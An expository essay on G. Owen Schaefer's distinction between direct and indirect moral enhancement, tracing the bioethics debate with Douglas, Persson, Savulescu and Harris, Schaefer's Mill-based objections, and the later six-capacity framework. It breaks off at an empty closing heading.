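# G. Owen Schaefer on Direct and Indirect Moral Enhancement

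## What separates direct from indirect moral enhancement

A moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a person's moral beliefs, motives or actions. Parents, schools and courts have always attempted this. A separate literature developed when bioethicists began to ask whether drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes might help, which they call moral bioenhancement.

G. Owen Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, argued that the term "moral enhancement" covers two quite different projects. In direct moral enhancement, whoever designs the intervention (the enhancer) has a view about what is right and tries to get the person being changed (the enhancee) to adopt it. In indirect moral enhancement, the enhancer tries to improve how the enhancee reaches moral views and acts on them, without prescribing what those views should be. Schaefer thought that widespread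 programmes of direct enhancement have a serious drawback, which indirect programmes largely avoid.

### The debate before Schaefer

Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, trace the debate to two papers in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. By April 2014 they had found 85 publications to review.

In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas set out to refute the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. His counter-example was a person who freely takes a drug to weaken "counter-moral emotions". These can interfere with every plausible kind of good motive, or are plainly bad motives themselves, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violence. Douglas claimed only that it is sometimes permissible for people to do this to themselves.

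Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a far larger claim in the other paper. They wanted biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice across whole societies, and held that if safe methods ever arrived, their use should be obligatory. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), a later defence of their argument, they argued that this was needed because human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, and technology is now putting the power to destroy life on Earth into more and more hands.

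John Harris, who had until then been enthusiastic about biomedical enhancement, objected to both proposals. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) doubted that anyone could dampen bad aversions without also dampening those necessary for morality, such as our aversion to torturers. He also feared for what he called, after Milton, the "freedom to fall". He thought education and general cognitive enhancement were a better remedy for prejudice, since it usually involves false beliefs.

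In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement* (2014), the Oxford doctoral thesis that led to the 2015 article, Schaefer considered what enhancers should do when people disagree about morality.

### The two definitions

The thesis begins by objecting to existing definitions of moral enhancement. Douglas had defined it by motives alone, which Schaefer thought left things out. For example, someone may be so severely depressed that very few of her beliefs move her to act. If she holds extremely racist beliefs, they make almost no difference to how she treats anyone, yet on some moral theories it would still be better for her not to hold them. A utilitarian may also call an intervention a moral enhancement because it makes a rich man give vast sums to effective charities, whatever his beliefs or motives.

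Persson and Savulescu's definition had a different fault. They included altruism and justice in the meaning of "moral enhancement", and so assumed an answer to a question on which moral theories differ. Schaefer's definition covers any moral improvement in a person's features. He concentrates on beliefs, motives and actions, and leaves open what counts as an improvement in them.

Within that broad class, Schaefer draws the line as follows:

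- An intervention is a direct moral enhancement when the enhancer designs it to bring someone's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer believes is morally correct.
- An intervention is an indirect moral enhancement when the enhancer designs it to make people reach morally correct ideas, motives or actions more reliably, without specifying what these are.

An enhancer who believes that it is wrong to kill the innocent, for instance, practises direct enhancement by instilling that belief or an inclination not to murder. The enhancer might be a state, a charity or some other body, but Schaefer mostly has in mind one that can reach a fairly large part of a population.

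Both definitions depend on what the enhancement is designed to do, and so on what the enhancer intends, regardless of whether the enhancer is right. A government that instils a false moral belief it thinks is true practises direct moral enhancement in this sense, even though it has presumably made its citizens worse. Schaefer defines the term this way because one of his objections to direct programmes is that enhancers are fallible, and a definition on which they were always right would beg the question against that objection. He adds that readers may reserve the word "enhancement" for real improvements, but they will still have to answer his other objections, which concern reasoning and individuality.

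Both direct and indirect moral enhancement can also use either biological or non-biological methods. Schaefer treats this as a separate distinction in the thesis. Drugs, neurosurgery and genetic manipulation are biological, while persuasion, inducement and brainwashing by purely psychological techniques are non-biological.

Anyone who tries to improve people's morals by improving their logic must believe that people who reason consistently tend to do better on moral questions. Schaefer concedes that this is a substantive claim, but it is about a process, so an indirect enhancer can hold it without taking a position on abortion or on how much the rich owe the poor. The enhancer will judge the intervention by whether the relevant capacity works better, not by whether the enhancee ends up agreeing with them.

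### Three drugs

Suppose government ministers believe that citizens care too little about one another, so they offer a pill that makes people more altruistic. This is a clear case of direct enhancement, because the ministers have decided that altruism is good and, by setting the dose, roughly how much of it morality requires.

Now suppose the pill instead weakens confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever supports the ideas one already has. Like the altruism pill, it acts on the brain, but Schaefer counts a drug that improves reasoning as an indirect enhancement because the supplier is helping people think through their moral ideas, not trying to get them to hold particular ones. Some people who take it may start giving to charity, while others may decide they had been giving for bad reasons and stop. Neither outcome would show that the pill had failed, since the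 ministers chose it for its effect on how people weigh evidence.

The definitions are harder to apply to a case that combines elements of both. An enhancer who wants more altruists hands out a reasoning drug, believing that better reasoners tend to become altruists. Schaefer classes this as direct, though an indirect enhancer might use the same pill. The enhancer justifies the drug by the conclusions that people reach after taking it, and would promote only those forms of reasoning that lead there, which Schaefer says "puts the cart before the horse". If the pill improved its users' reasoning but they became less altruistic, this enhancer would look for another pill, whereas one who wanted better reasoning would keep supplying it.

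This also limits how an indirect enhancer may check results. If the ministers judged the anti-bias pill by whether people came to share the ministers' views, they would turn it into a direct enhancement. To keep it indirect, they can measure little more than whether the bias has shrunk.

A drawback of drawing the line here is that nobody can tell from an intervention's chemistry or effects whether it is direct or indirect. Motives are also often mixed. An official may want citizens to think clearly and also expect clear thinking to favour her own party, and the definitions alone do not settle which kind of enhancement her programme is.

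### Hard cases

Schaefer acknowledges that the definition of direct enhancement, read literally, includes much that few people would call moral enhancement. He objects that widespread direct programmes suppress dissent, cut short people's own reasoning and replace their will with the enhancer's. An intervention can be direct without doing any of these things, so his objections may not apply to all of the cases the definition includes.

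A vegetarian who gives a friend reasons to stop eating meat is technically attempting direct moral enhancement, because she is trying to bring the friend's beliefs into line with her own. But she appeals to reasons and leaves the decision to the friend, which Schaefer thinks is enough to escape most of the objections to direct enhancement.

Punishment is also direct, strictly speaking. A legislature that fines people for dumping waste wants their conduct to match its idea of right conduct. But people can pay the fine and still think, and say, that the law is foolish. Schaefer regards punishment as relatively immune to his objections as long as the state leaves ideas and motives intact and does not punish people for holding or spreading them. On his view, states should not design punishments to work by altering offenders' ideas or motives. He does not expect this to change much in practice,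 because deterrence and retribution would still justify imprisonment, and a court that uses punishment to convince offenders that they did wrong is offering a sort of rational argument.

Propaganda is direct, and it characteristically produces conformity by bypassing people's reasoning, so the objections to direct enhancement apply in full even though no drug is involved. But Schaefer suspects that biological methods could be worse, because they may isolate particular psychological functions and bypass reasoning more efficiently than posters or broadcasts.

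Moral education can be direct or indirect, depending on how it is taught. Lessons that drill in principles without reflection are direct, and Schaefer's objections apply to them. He prefers public teaching that shows students how to think through moral issues without insisting on the answers, which is indirect by his definition. A teacher who stages a free discussion to lead the class to a fixed conclusion looks more like the enhancer who hands out reasoning drugs to make people altruistic. Schaefer allows parents more room to be dogmatic with their own children, because children have limited autonomy anyway and a state that merely permits such upbringing does not reduce disagreement across society.

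The distinction between direct and indirect enhancement is hardest to apply to emotions. In principle, an enhancer could tune people's emotional processing so that it led more reliably to moral ideas, motives and behaviour, whatever those turned out to be. This would be indirect enhancement, and Schaefer mentions the possibility in a note but doesn't pursue it. One can say what good reasoning looks like (it is consistent, for instance) before knowing what conclusions it will produce. It is much less clear how anyone would identify proper emotional functioning without looking at whether the results are moral. An enhancer who claims to be tuning emotions indirectly may therefore be applying a moral theory without admitting it, in which case the enhancement is direct and the objections to direct enhancement apply.

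Direct and indirect enhancement can be hard to tell apart. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, imagines a judge, James, who grew up in a racist environment and knows that his emotional responses still incline him to give African-American defendants harsher sentences. A drug would reduce this bias. The drug resembles the pill for confirmation bias, except that calling the judge's reaction a bias assumes that race is irrelevant to the sentence. Schaefer lists whether race is ever relevant to a decision among the questions that a direct enhancer has to answer. So if a justice ministry gave the drug to every judge on the assumption that race is irrelevant, it would seem to be practising direct enhancement, even if the assumption was correct.

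Schaefer treats voluntary self-enhancement, such as James's own decision to take the drug, as a way to reduce akrasia, which means acting against one's considered judgment of what is best to do. He places akrasia reduction under the indirect approach, but admits that this classification may be controversial.

### Other uses of the same words

Other authors in the debate use "direct" and "indirect" differently, so it is easy to misread one author in light of another. Douglas uses "directly" to describe the psychological route by which emotions are changed. When he writes of modulating emotions directly, he means changing them without first making a person's beliefs or reasoning more accurate.

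Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, distinguish direct from indirect means by what the intervention targets. On their account, indirect means such as education and talk therapy aim to change thought and behaviour, and through them the brain. Direct means such as deep brain stimulation aim to change the brain, and through it thought and behaviour.

The two classifications agree that the altruism pill is direct and that lessons in how to think through a moral problem are indirect. They disagree about much else, including the pill for confirmation bias, which is indirect for Schaefer and direct for Focquaert and Schermer. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, in a commentary on their work, imagines a state that organises nationwide screenings of a film about refugees, which changes many viewers' opinions on immigration. By Focquaert and Schermer's definition, the film is a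 typical indirect intervention because it reaches people through their eyes and ears. Schaefer would have to call it direct if the state showed it in order to produce those opinions.

Bublitz also objected that mind and brain are not separate targets, because every intervention, including talk therapy, first acts through a physical process in the brain, and nobody can alter a mental state without altering the corresponding brain state. Focquaert and Schermer agreed that distinguishing interventions by whether they primarily target mind or brain is "ontologically meaningless". They said their distinction concerned how a change comes about, and that what matters morally is whether the person takes an active part in that process. Schaefer's distinction avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the enhancer was trying to achieve, not on separating mind from brain.

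The labels "direct" and "indirect" can confuse, and in the thesis Schaefer considers using "substantive" and "procedural" instead. He grants that these may seem more intuitive but rejects them as somewhat misleading. An indirect enhancer also has substantive commitments, namely claims about which processes tend to lead to moral outcomes, so it would be wrong to reserve "substantive" for direct enhancement. "Procedural" could imply that sound procedures always yield the right moral answer, or that morality simply consists in following certain rational procedures. Schaefer's approach requires neither view. He claims only that some processes will tend towards good outcomes, though they may not give the best result in every case.

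## The case against widespread direct enhancement

Schaefer argues against programmes that would morally enhance a large part of a population. He leaves aside Douglas's weaker claim about people who choose to enhance themselves.

Schaefer objects to the aim of bringing as many people as possible round to one view of what is moral, even when no one is forced. A state could pursue this aim by making everyone take a drug, but most people already object to governments interfering with citizens' bodies without consent. Schaefer's objection also covers softer methods. A state might subsidise a pill that it thinks makes people better, teach its moral views in public schools, or ban only those interventions that it thinks make people worse. His thesis adds that a charity could pay people to change themselves, or that friends might press one another to do so.

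In his thesis, Schaefer imagines an enhancer who thinks that society ought to promote moral enhancement. This is itself a moral belief, so the enhancer has a reason to instil it along with the others. A public that had been lukewarm about the programme would come out of it enthusiastic and ask for more. Schaefer finds this disturbing but doesn't count his discomfort as an objection. To explain what is wrong, he draws three arguments from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which defended freedom of opinion and individuality against censorship and pressure to conform. He does not rely on Mill's utilitarianism.

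### Fallibility

The argument from fallibility runs roughly as follows:

1. People are often wrong about morality, and enhancers are no exception.
2. Societies discover and correct their moral errors largely because some people dissent from the prevailing view.
3. A widespread direct programme reduces dissent, because strengthening people's attachment to some ideas or motives weakens, at least relatively, their attachment to contrary ones.
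4. So the programme makes moral errors harder to correct, including the enhancers' own.

Anyone who proposes widespread direct enhancement accepts that most people are fallible, since infallible people wouldn't need enhancing. But fallibility alone is a weak objection, because every law rests on somebody's fallible judgment. Mill answered that acting on an opinion that has survived open challenge is very different from "assuming its truth for the purpose of not permitting its refutation". A bad enhancement may be harder to reverse than a bad tax, because it may leave fewer voters inclined to complain and press for repeal.

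Schaefer thinks this should worry pessimists about moral progress as well as optimists, since someone who believes that public morality has declined should still want society to be able to recover. He also does not think that enhancers can avoid the problem by improving only behaviour. Almost all the available methods work by changing how people think, so it is hard to imagine widespread compliance with a moral standard without widespread agreement with it.

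The argument's strength depends on how far dissent would fall, and Schaefer became more cautious about this. In his thesis, he wrote that the ultimate effect of large programmes is "to eliminate or vastly reduce dissent". In the article, he says only that there must be at least a relative reduction in contrary ideas or motives. This claim is easier to believe but makes the argument weaker. A censor stops people from hearing an opinion at all, but if a programme raised support for foreign aid from, say, 60 to 70 per cent, nearly a third of the population could still argue against it.

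Schaefer considers a programme that reaches only half or three-quarters of society. He argues that even then, the enhanced would be united enough to form a party and hold power indefinitely, and would mainly talk to one another and reinforce their existing beliefs. This seems hasty because it assumes that the programme would unite people on enough issues to sustain a party, which a modest increase in altruism might not do.

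Another compromise would be to enhance people's critical thinking at the same time. Schaefer replies that if disagreement still falls, the original problem remains, and if it doesn't, the enhancers have achieved nothing by their own standards. He acknowledges that the compromise could escape this dilemma if people disagreed as much as before but from different starting points, for example because everyone had become somewhat more altruistic. He admits that such a society could still correct itself, though with more difficulty. This added difficulty is a real drawback, but a much less serious one than moral stagnation.

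### Traits that everyone agrees on

Defenders of moral enhancement might reply that they would make only uncontroversial changes, such as strengthening altruism and a sense of justice or weakening racism and violent aggression. Schaefer responds that people stop agreeing once an enhancer has to decide exactly what to change and by how much.

Justice is the clearest example, since most people think it is good but disagree about what it is. In the thesis, Schaefer discusses experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Serotonin seems to make people less likely to reject unfair offers. But this makes them less just only if justice involves valuing equality and punishing people who violate it, and many would dispute both.

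Even if people agreed about what each trait involved, they would disagree about the right amount. Someone with too little aggression may fail to defend others from attack. Traits are also linked. Schaefer cites studies in which the hormone oxytocin seemed to increase both cooperation and favouritism towards one's own group. He doubts that a more precise drug would separate the two, because favouring one's group is arguably a form of cooperation.

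This is a good reply to programmes for altruism or justice. It is less convincing against programmes to reduce racism, and Schaefer grants in a note to the thesis that people clearly agree the ideal amount of racism is none. There he relies on side effects, such as the possibility that less racist people would also cooperate less with their own group. His objection about content and balance would be weak against a drug that had no such effects.

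### The threat of catastrophe

Persson and Savulescu's case for moral bioenhancement rests on the danger of "ultimate harm", an event after which worthwhile life would never exist again. Douglas (2015) explains in *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement* that they regard this as indefinitely bad because nobody can say how much future value it would prevent. A defender of direct programmes could therefore accept everything Schaefer says about progress and still think a stagnant society is better than no society.

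Schaefer replies with an argument from Mill. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius was wise and well-meaning, yet he persecuted Christians because he believed society would fall apart without unity of doctrine. Many rulers have justified suppression in the same way. Even if today's enhancers are right about one catastrophe, a society that can no longer correct its moral views may be unable to avoid the next one.

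The example is a good reason to be suspicious when someone says that survival requires conformity. But it doesn't show that the claim is false in this case, and extinction would also prevent a society from correcting its errors. The answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much enhancement would reduce the risk. In his survey of the debate, Douglas reports Harris's objection that the lone malevolent agents who most worry Persson and Savulescu would probably avoid enhancement. Persson and Savulescu replied that ordinary moral failings, spread across many people, can also lead to disaster, as with climate change, and that enhancement could help here without reaching everyone. But if partial uptake is enough, more dissenters will remain, so the harm that Schaefer describes should also be smaller.

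Schaefer is inconsistent about how much his arguments prove. After presenting all three, he calls the widespread promotion of direct enhancement "untenable and wrongheaded". In his conclusion, he says we should avoid such a programme if at all possible, but concedes that its drawbacks may not be decisive, especially if humanity's survival depends on it. The concession is easier to defend, because he gives reasons to value moral progress but none to think that it outweighs survival.

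### Reasoning for oneself

Dissent might also matter for reasons other than correcting errors. Schaefer argues that it is good in itself for people to reach their moral views by deliberating, alone and with others. He appeals to Socrates' claim that the unexamined life is not worth living, though Schaefer thinks a weaker version is enough. He also mentions the philosopher Alison Hills, who argued that moral understanding usually comes from one's own reflection and not from accepting what others say.

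Schaefer turns this into an objection by claiming that people seldom debate or reflect on questions about which nobody disagrees. If a programme removed most disagreement about a moral question, discussion of it would fade. Any deliberation that continued would be something of a formality, because the enhancers would have "rigged the game" to produce the result they wanted.

Schaefer thinks a united society could not keep deliberation alive by staging debates in which some people defend views that nobody holds, because real reasoning requires people to be open to the possibility that they are wrong. This seems right, but his argument relies heavily on the psychological claim that people who agree with each other lack this openness, and he offers no evidence for it. The claim is plausible for a question on which everyone agrees completely, but less so for a trait like altruism, since people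 who care about strangers still have plenty to argue about, such as which strangers to help and how much to give.

An enhancer might instead change the intuitions and emotions that people reason from, without changing how they reason. Schaefer conceded in the thesis that this would avoid the objection from reasoning. He replied instead that we have no grounds for trusting the enhancer's basic intuitions over the enhancee's. Having the power to change someone's mind is no evidence of being right, and moral disputes have no test as widely accepted as the observations that can settle many factual disputes.

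By the time of the article, Schaefer had withdrawn the concession, arguing that intuitions and emotions are part of reasoning, so altering them to reach a chosen result interferes with reasoning. This closes a gap in his objection but makes it very broad. A charity that prints a photograph of a starving child is also trying to change the feelings people reason from in order to get a particular result.

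### Individuality

Mill compared people who let others choose their way of life to steam engines. On Schaefer's reading, the worry is that a steam engine has no will of its own. Schaefer thinks it matters that our beliefs, motives and actions originate with us. In his view, direct enhancement replaces the enhanced person's judgment of what is good with the enhancer's, and he calls this will-substitution.

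One objection is that genes, upbringing and society have already shaped everyone's moral views, so it is unclear what anyone would lose if an enhancer shaped them too. Schaefer responds with two cases. In the first, Alex punches Ben because she intensely dislikes him. In the second, she punches him because Carlos uses a mind-control device to make her do it. Alex seems responsible only in the first case. But if all outside causes were alike, there would be no difference between the cases, since something outside Alex ultimately caused her to act in both.

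Schaefer concludes that we should accept some form of compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if their actions have prior causes. He acknowledges that some compatibilists would treat the two cases alike, so he needs a form on which it is especially bad for the cause to be another agent's will. He therefore suggests that it is best for beliefs and actions to come from reason, next best from nature, and worst from someone else's will.

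It is doubtful that the mind-control case supports all of this. Carlos's device overrides Alex on one occasion, whereas a pill that made her less hostile would leave her acting on motives she has and can reflect on. In the thesis, Schaefer admits that biological enhancement is not the constantly active mind control of science fiction, but he calls it close because some changes to people's moral ideas would come almost entirely from the enhancer. The ranking also implies, oddly, that kindness drilled into someone by strict parents is worse, in this respect, than kindness she was born with.

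Schaefer cites Douglas in support of the individuality argument. In an article on moral conformity and moral worth, Douglas wrote that if A imposes a "brute conformity enhancement" on B, B's later conduct "might be thought to originate not in B's deliberation, but in A's", which might make it less praiseworthy. John Danaher, who wrote about the article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that conformity is brute when someone's actions fit the moral reasons but the person hasn't deliberated about them.

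Douglas's article is more favorable to direct means than this passage suggests. In a second post for the IEET, Danaher describes the article's example of Andrew, a doctor from a racist household who feels an aversion to treating non-white patients. Andrew knows that the aversion is wrong and has it removed by magnetic brain stimulation. He can then treat these patients because he believes he should, as a Kantian would require. Since he chose the procedure, his motives still seem to originate in him. Danaher concludes that the argument from origins is at best a reason to avoid coerced enhancement.

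Schaefer's individuality argument is weakest against the soft programmes that he particularly wanted to cover. If a state subsidised the procedure and Andrew chose it for his own reasons, it is hard to see how the state's will would have replaced his. The argument is strongest against compulsory programmes, which Schaefer thinks are objectionable anyway.

### Lost disagreement or bypassed reasoning?

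Successful arguments also reduce dissent. If a philosopher persuaded nearly everyone that eating meat is wrong, the practice would have as few defenders as if a pill had changed people's minds. Schaefer doesn't object to argument, however, because it leaves the decision to the listener.

In the thesis, Schaefer adds that encouraging people to argue usually produces more disagreement. When it does produce agreement, the agreement is more likely to be correct, and a better argument can always overturn it. Most of these reasons concern how people came to agree and whether they could change their minds again, rather than how many people agree.

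In a note, Schaefer accepts that if people reasoned better, they might come to agree on questions where irrationality had divided them. He doesn't regard this as a loss, because disagreement can lose its value when it comes solely from irrationality. A supporter of direct enhancement might then argue that racists disagree with her only because they are irrational, so a pill that removed their dissent would destroy nothing of value. Schaefer could reply that the pill wouldn't make them more rational, but he would then be objecting to the way it bypassed their reasoning rather than to the loss of disagreement.

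The bypassing of reasoning therefore seems to be the more basic objection. The argument from fallibility can still add the point that people whose views depend on a drug may respond less well to new arguments. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from drug to drug. For example, someone whom a pill has made more sympathetic could still stop giving to a charity after reading that it harms the people it serves.

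### Enhancement that depends on reasons

If the main objection to direct enhancement is that it bypasses reasoning, the objection would largely not apply to a direct enhancement that didn't. Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that effective moral bioenhancement does not bypass reasoning. They were replying to Harris, who feared that drugs would bypass moral deliberation, and they do not discuss Schaefer.

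On their account, enhancing sympathy means making people capable of more sympathy in response to reasons for it, such as someone's suffering, rather than making them feel waves of it for no reason. A drug that clouded people's awareness of suffering therefore could not enhance their sympathy. They also point out that people often judge correctly that they should help the global poor but aren't motivated enough to do it. More sympathy would make these people more likely to do what they already believe is right.

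Harris (2016) replied in *Moral Blindness* by distinguishing improving morality from increasing people's motivation to be moral. For Schaefer's purposes, the enhancee's prior beliefs matter more. If she already thinks she should give more, strengthening her resolve helps her follow her own judgment, and Schaefer would call a programme that aimed only at this indirect. But Douglas describes a woman who has concluded after reflection that she owes the poor nothing, and who does not want the sympathy she feels for them. If social pressure led her to take a drug that increased this sympathy, many compatibilists would say that it made her less free. A programme that gave the drug to everyone would reach both kinds of people. Persson and Savulescu have a good answer to the charge that enhanced sympathy must be unreasoning, but the enhancer would still be deciding how much weight everyone should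 give to other people's suffering when they deliberate.

They also defend a more extreme thought experiment, the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind, without her noticing, whenever she is about to commit murder, torture, rape or something similarly grave. They don't count it as moral enhancement, because it removes the ability to do wrong without improving anyone's motives. They accept that the lost freedom is bad in itself but think that preventing such harm justifies it. Anyone the machine never had to stop would still deserve praise for acting well.

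Harris asked who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts it prevents, but that some entries, such as killing and torturing innocent people who haven't consented, would be permanent. If members of the assembly were about to remove one of these, the machine would change their minds. This is what Mill meant by assuming that an opinion is true in order to prevent its refutation. Few people would want to reopen the question of torturing innocents, but somebody would have to decide which other entries should be permanent, and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

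## How indirect enhancement is supposed to work

An indirect enhancer tries to make people more moral without first deciding which acts are wrong, a decision the designers of the God Machine would have to make before switching it on. In the 2015 article, Schaefer proposes doing this by helping people reason better and by helping them do what they already think best. He leaves it to empirical researchers to find out which interventions would work.

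### Better reasoning

Harris had already suggested that cognitive enhancement could make people more moral by correcting their false beliefs. Schaefer agrees but thinks this would not achieve much. A witness with a better memory may help a jury find out whether Joan killed Anne, and so whether Joan did wrong. But a better memory won't help anyone decide whether killing is always wrong. Schaefer suggests three improvements that he thinks would help with that question too.

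The first is logic. Whatever the correct moral views are, they should be consistent with one another, so people who contradict themselves must be wrong about something. In his thesis, Schaefer imagines someone who believes that all corrupt politicians should be punished, however mild the corruption. She also believes that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt but should go unpunished because the politician does so much good. These beliefs can't all be true, and someone with a better grasp of logic is more likely to notice. Better logic also helps people work out what their principles imply in new situations.

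People also need to understand the concepts they use. Someone who believes that killing is wrong has to know what counts as killing before the belief can guide her. If her idea of killing is vague, she may draw conclusions that don't follow, or misjudge other people's arguments because she misunderstands their claims.

Finally, people could become less biased. Philosophers disagree about which considerations matter morally, but Schaefer thinks it is less controversial that some do not. For example, the wording of a question shouldn't change the answer, and people shouldn't adopt an absurd belief because everyone around them holds it. If such things influence people less, their judgments will depend more on whatever does matter.

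### Acting on one's judgment

Someone may conclude that she ought to give a large sum to charity because it would save several lives, but then keep the money. Schaefer thinks that reducing this kind of akrasia would usually make people behave better. One way is to strengthen the will in general. He mentions treatments for addiction and poor impulse control as existing examples.

The other method is to change the particular desire that gets in the way. This looks like direct enhancement, since it aims at a specific motive. Schaefer's solution is for the state to permit people to do this to themselves, and perhaps fund research into methods, but not pressure anyone. The person then acts on her own view of what is right, and the state doesn't need to have one. He accepts that perhaps only a handful of people would care enough to do it.

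Both methods depend on considered judgments being better guides than the impulses that conflict with them. Schaefer argues in his thesis that someone who deliberates can weigh an impulse along with everything else she thinks relevant, whereas the impulse reflects very little of this. She may still weigh things badly, but she has had the chance to notice what the impulse leaves out.

Suppose a person's judgment conflicts with an impulse 100 times, and each time she has two options, exactly one of which is right. If her judgment is right in 60 cases, she will act rightly 60 times by always following it and 40 times by always following her impulses. Always following her judgment is better only if it is right in more than 50 cases. In a note, Schaefer sets a similar minimum for indirect enhancement, which must improve people morally more often than it makes them worse. He doesn't say whether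 a larger margin is needed.

But hardly anyone gives in to every impulse, and a stronger will changes what someone does only when she would otherwise have given in. Suppose the same person gives in 30 times, and her judgment was right in only 12 of those cases. She now acts rightly 66 times, 48 by following her judgment and 18 by giving in. With perfect self-control, she would act rightly only 60 times. So strengthening someone's will could make her behave worse if she tends to give in when her judgment is wrong, even if judgment is the better guide overall.

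In the thesis, Schaefer considers a related objection that people may already be good at choosing when to give in to an impulse. He replies that his reasons for trusting people to choose between conflicting moral intuitions don't apply to choices between a considered judgment and an impulse. This removes one reason to think people give in at the right times, but it doesn't show that they give in at the wrong ones.

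### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known example of akrasia, or weakness of will, leading someone to do the right thing comes from Mark Twain. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett brought it into the debate about akrasia. Huckleberry Finn is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck concludes that he shouldn't help Jim because doing so wrongs Jim's owner, but he can't bring himself to turn Jim in, and he thinks of this as weakness. If someone had cured Huck's akrasia, he would have turned Jim in, and Jim would have gone back to slavery.

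Schaefer thinks Huck's case is striking because it is so unusual. It is also fictional and somewhat contrived. He says that when people think of times they failed to do what they thought they should, they mostly think of cases like the unmade donation. His thesis adds the examples of being less honest, or less considerate to friends, than one thinks one should be. He also argues that cases like Huck's should be rare because people take more into account when they deliberate than when they act on impulse.

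Appealing to everyday cases is awkward for an indirect enhancer. Counting the unmade donation as a moral failure assumes that giving would have been right, and Schaefer wants enhancers to do without such verdicts. He recognises this difficulty in his thesis, so he rules out appeals to particular cases, including Huck's, and relies on the general argument about deliberation. That argument is plausible for people who deliberate from roughly sound premises. But Huck deliberated and still reached the wrong answer, because he started from what a slave-owning society had taught him.

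### Six capacities

Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) worked out the reasoning half of the proposal in more detail in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*. They wanted to make people such as jurors, officials and members of ethics committees more morally reliable, by which they meant more likely to reach the right moral conclusion.

Schaefer and Savulescu started from the political philosopher John Rawls's 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". Rawls hoped to derive moral principles from the judgments of "competent judges". He couldn't define these judges as people who accept the right principles, because he was still trying to find those principles. He therefore defined them by their characteristics, regardless of their opinions. Schaefer and Savulescu borrow this idea but not the rest of Rawls's procedure.

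Rawls's judges are intelligent, know about the world and the facts of the case, are willing to change their minds, and understand other people's interests. Schaefer and Savulescu replace intelligence with logical competence and conceptual understanding, because intelligence tests also measure skills, such as arithmetic, that have little to do with most moral reasoning. They also treat avoiding bias as a separate capacity, whereas Rawls only mentions it in passing. Their other three capacities are empirical competence, openness to revision and empathetic understanding, none of which had its own heading in the 2015 article.

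Empirical competence means being good at establishing non-moral facts. Suppose everyone who takes bribes should be punished. Whether Senator Barney should be punished then depends on whether he took one. Someone who remembers events accurately and knows what counts as a bribe is more likely to get this right. This is much the same as Harris's suggestion. Schaefer and Savulescu admit that empirical competence isn't strictly procedural, because it concerns the content of people's beliefs, but they include it because those beliefs aren't moral ones.

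Openness matters because someone can notice a contradiction in her views and decide to live with it. A person who never changes her mind gains nothing from being good at spotting her own mistakes. Schaefer and Savulescu allow that some stubbornness may be reasonable, since people who constantly revise their views are hard to rely on. But they object to keeping a view after recognizing that a criticism of it is devastating.

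The greatest change is the inclusion of empathy, because Schaefer had doubted in 2015 that anyone could improve emotions without relying on a moral theory. Schaefer and Savulescu address this doubt by distinguishing empathy from sympathy. Sympathy usually includes a desire to relieve suffering, so an enhancer who promotes it has already decided that people ought to relieve suffering. Empathy, as they use the word, means understanding what an experience is like for someone else. People who can imagine being tortured will better understand what is at stake when they debate whether torture could ever be justified.

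Rawls also wanted judges to react to other people's interests as if those interests were their own. Schaefer and Savulescu drop this requirement because people differ. A judge who hardly notices pain, for example, would underestimate how badly it affects others. The remaining requirement is fairly neutral, but it is weaker than the word "empathy" suggests, because a cruel person may understand his victim's pain very well and not care about it.

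Akrasia is not on the list because the framework concerns how people judge, not whether they act on their judgments. Schaefer and Savulescu say that reducing it may be a good supplement. They also don't claim that the six capacities are necessary or sufficient for moral reliability. They expect only that people who improve in these capacities will generally make better moral judgments than they would have otherwise.

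### Garbage in, garbage out

A computer that processes bad data correctly still produces bad results, and moral reasoning may work the same way. Schaefer and Savulescu illustrate the problem with Huck. If he had reasoned better, he might have dismissed his friendship with Jim as a bias, followed his principles consistently and turned Jim in.

They first reply that the objection is only about logic, whereas Huck would also have had the other five capacities. If he knew more, he might reject the factual claims people used to defend slavery, such as natural inferiority. If he had more empathy, he would better understand what slavery would be like for Jim. If he were more open, he might question his sympathy for Jim, but he might also question what society had taught him. This is a good reply about Huck, whose principles depended partly on falsehoods. It wouldn't help with someone who had the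 facts right and still thought that some people's suffering didn't matter.

In their second reply, Schaefer and Savulescu argue that people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs gain something by resolving it, even if they are as likely to give up the true belief as the false one, because they no longer hold a set of beliefs that can't all be true. But this gain is very small. The person who wants to spare her favourite politician could become consistent by deciding that mild corruption is fine, and she might then be wrong about more cases than before. In a note to the thesis, Schaefer concedes that a gain of this kind wouldn't improve anyone's actions.

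If people usually resolved contradictions by giving up the true belief, greater consistency would make them less reliable. Schaefer and Savulescu see no good reason to expect this, and point out that their programme would already reduce biases that push people towards the wrong choice. Their reply seems too quick. Huck's neighbours all learned the same false principles, and a whole society could resolve its contradictions in the same wrong direction without anyone breaking their own standards of good reasoning.

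In his thesis, Schaefer had defended a more ambitious answer, which he calls moral optimism. It holds that people's basic moral intuitions, the ones they don't infer from anything else, are more likely to be right than wrong. His argument has two premises:

1. One's own basic intuitions are generally reliable. Anyone who is confident in her moral views must assume this, because those views ultimately depend on choosing between intuitions.
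2. Other people's basic intuitions are as reliable as one's own, since nobody has general grounds for thinking that hers are special.

It follows that everyone's basic intuitions are generally reliable. The second premise is reasonable, but the support for the first shows only what confident people have to assume, and their confidence could be mistaken. Someone who learned that her intuitions were no better than those of Huck's neighbours might well conclude that she should trust her own less.

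### How neutral is the standard?

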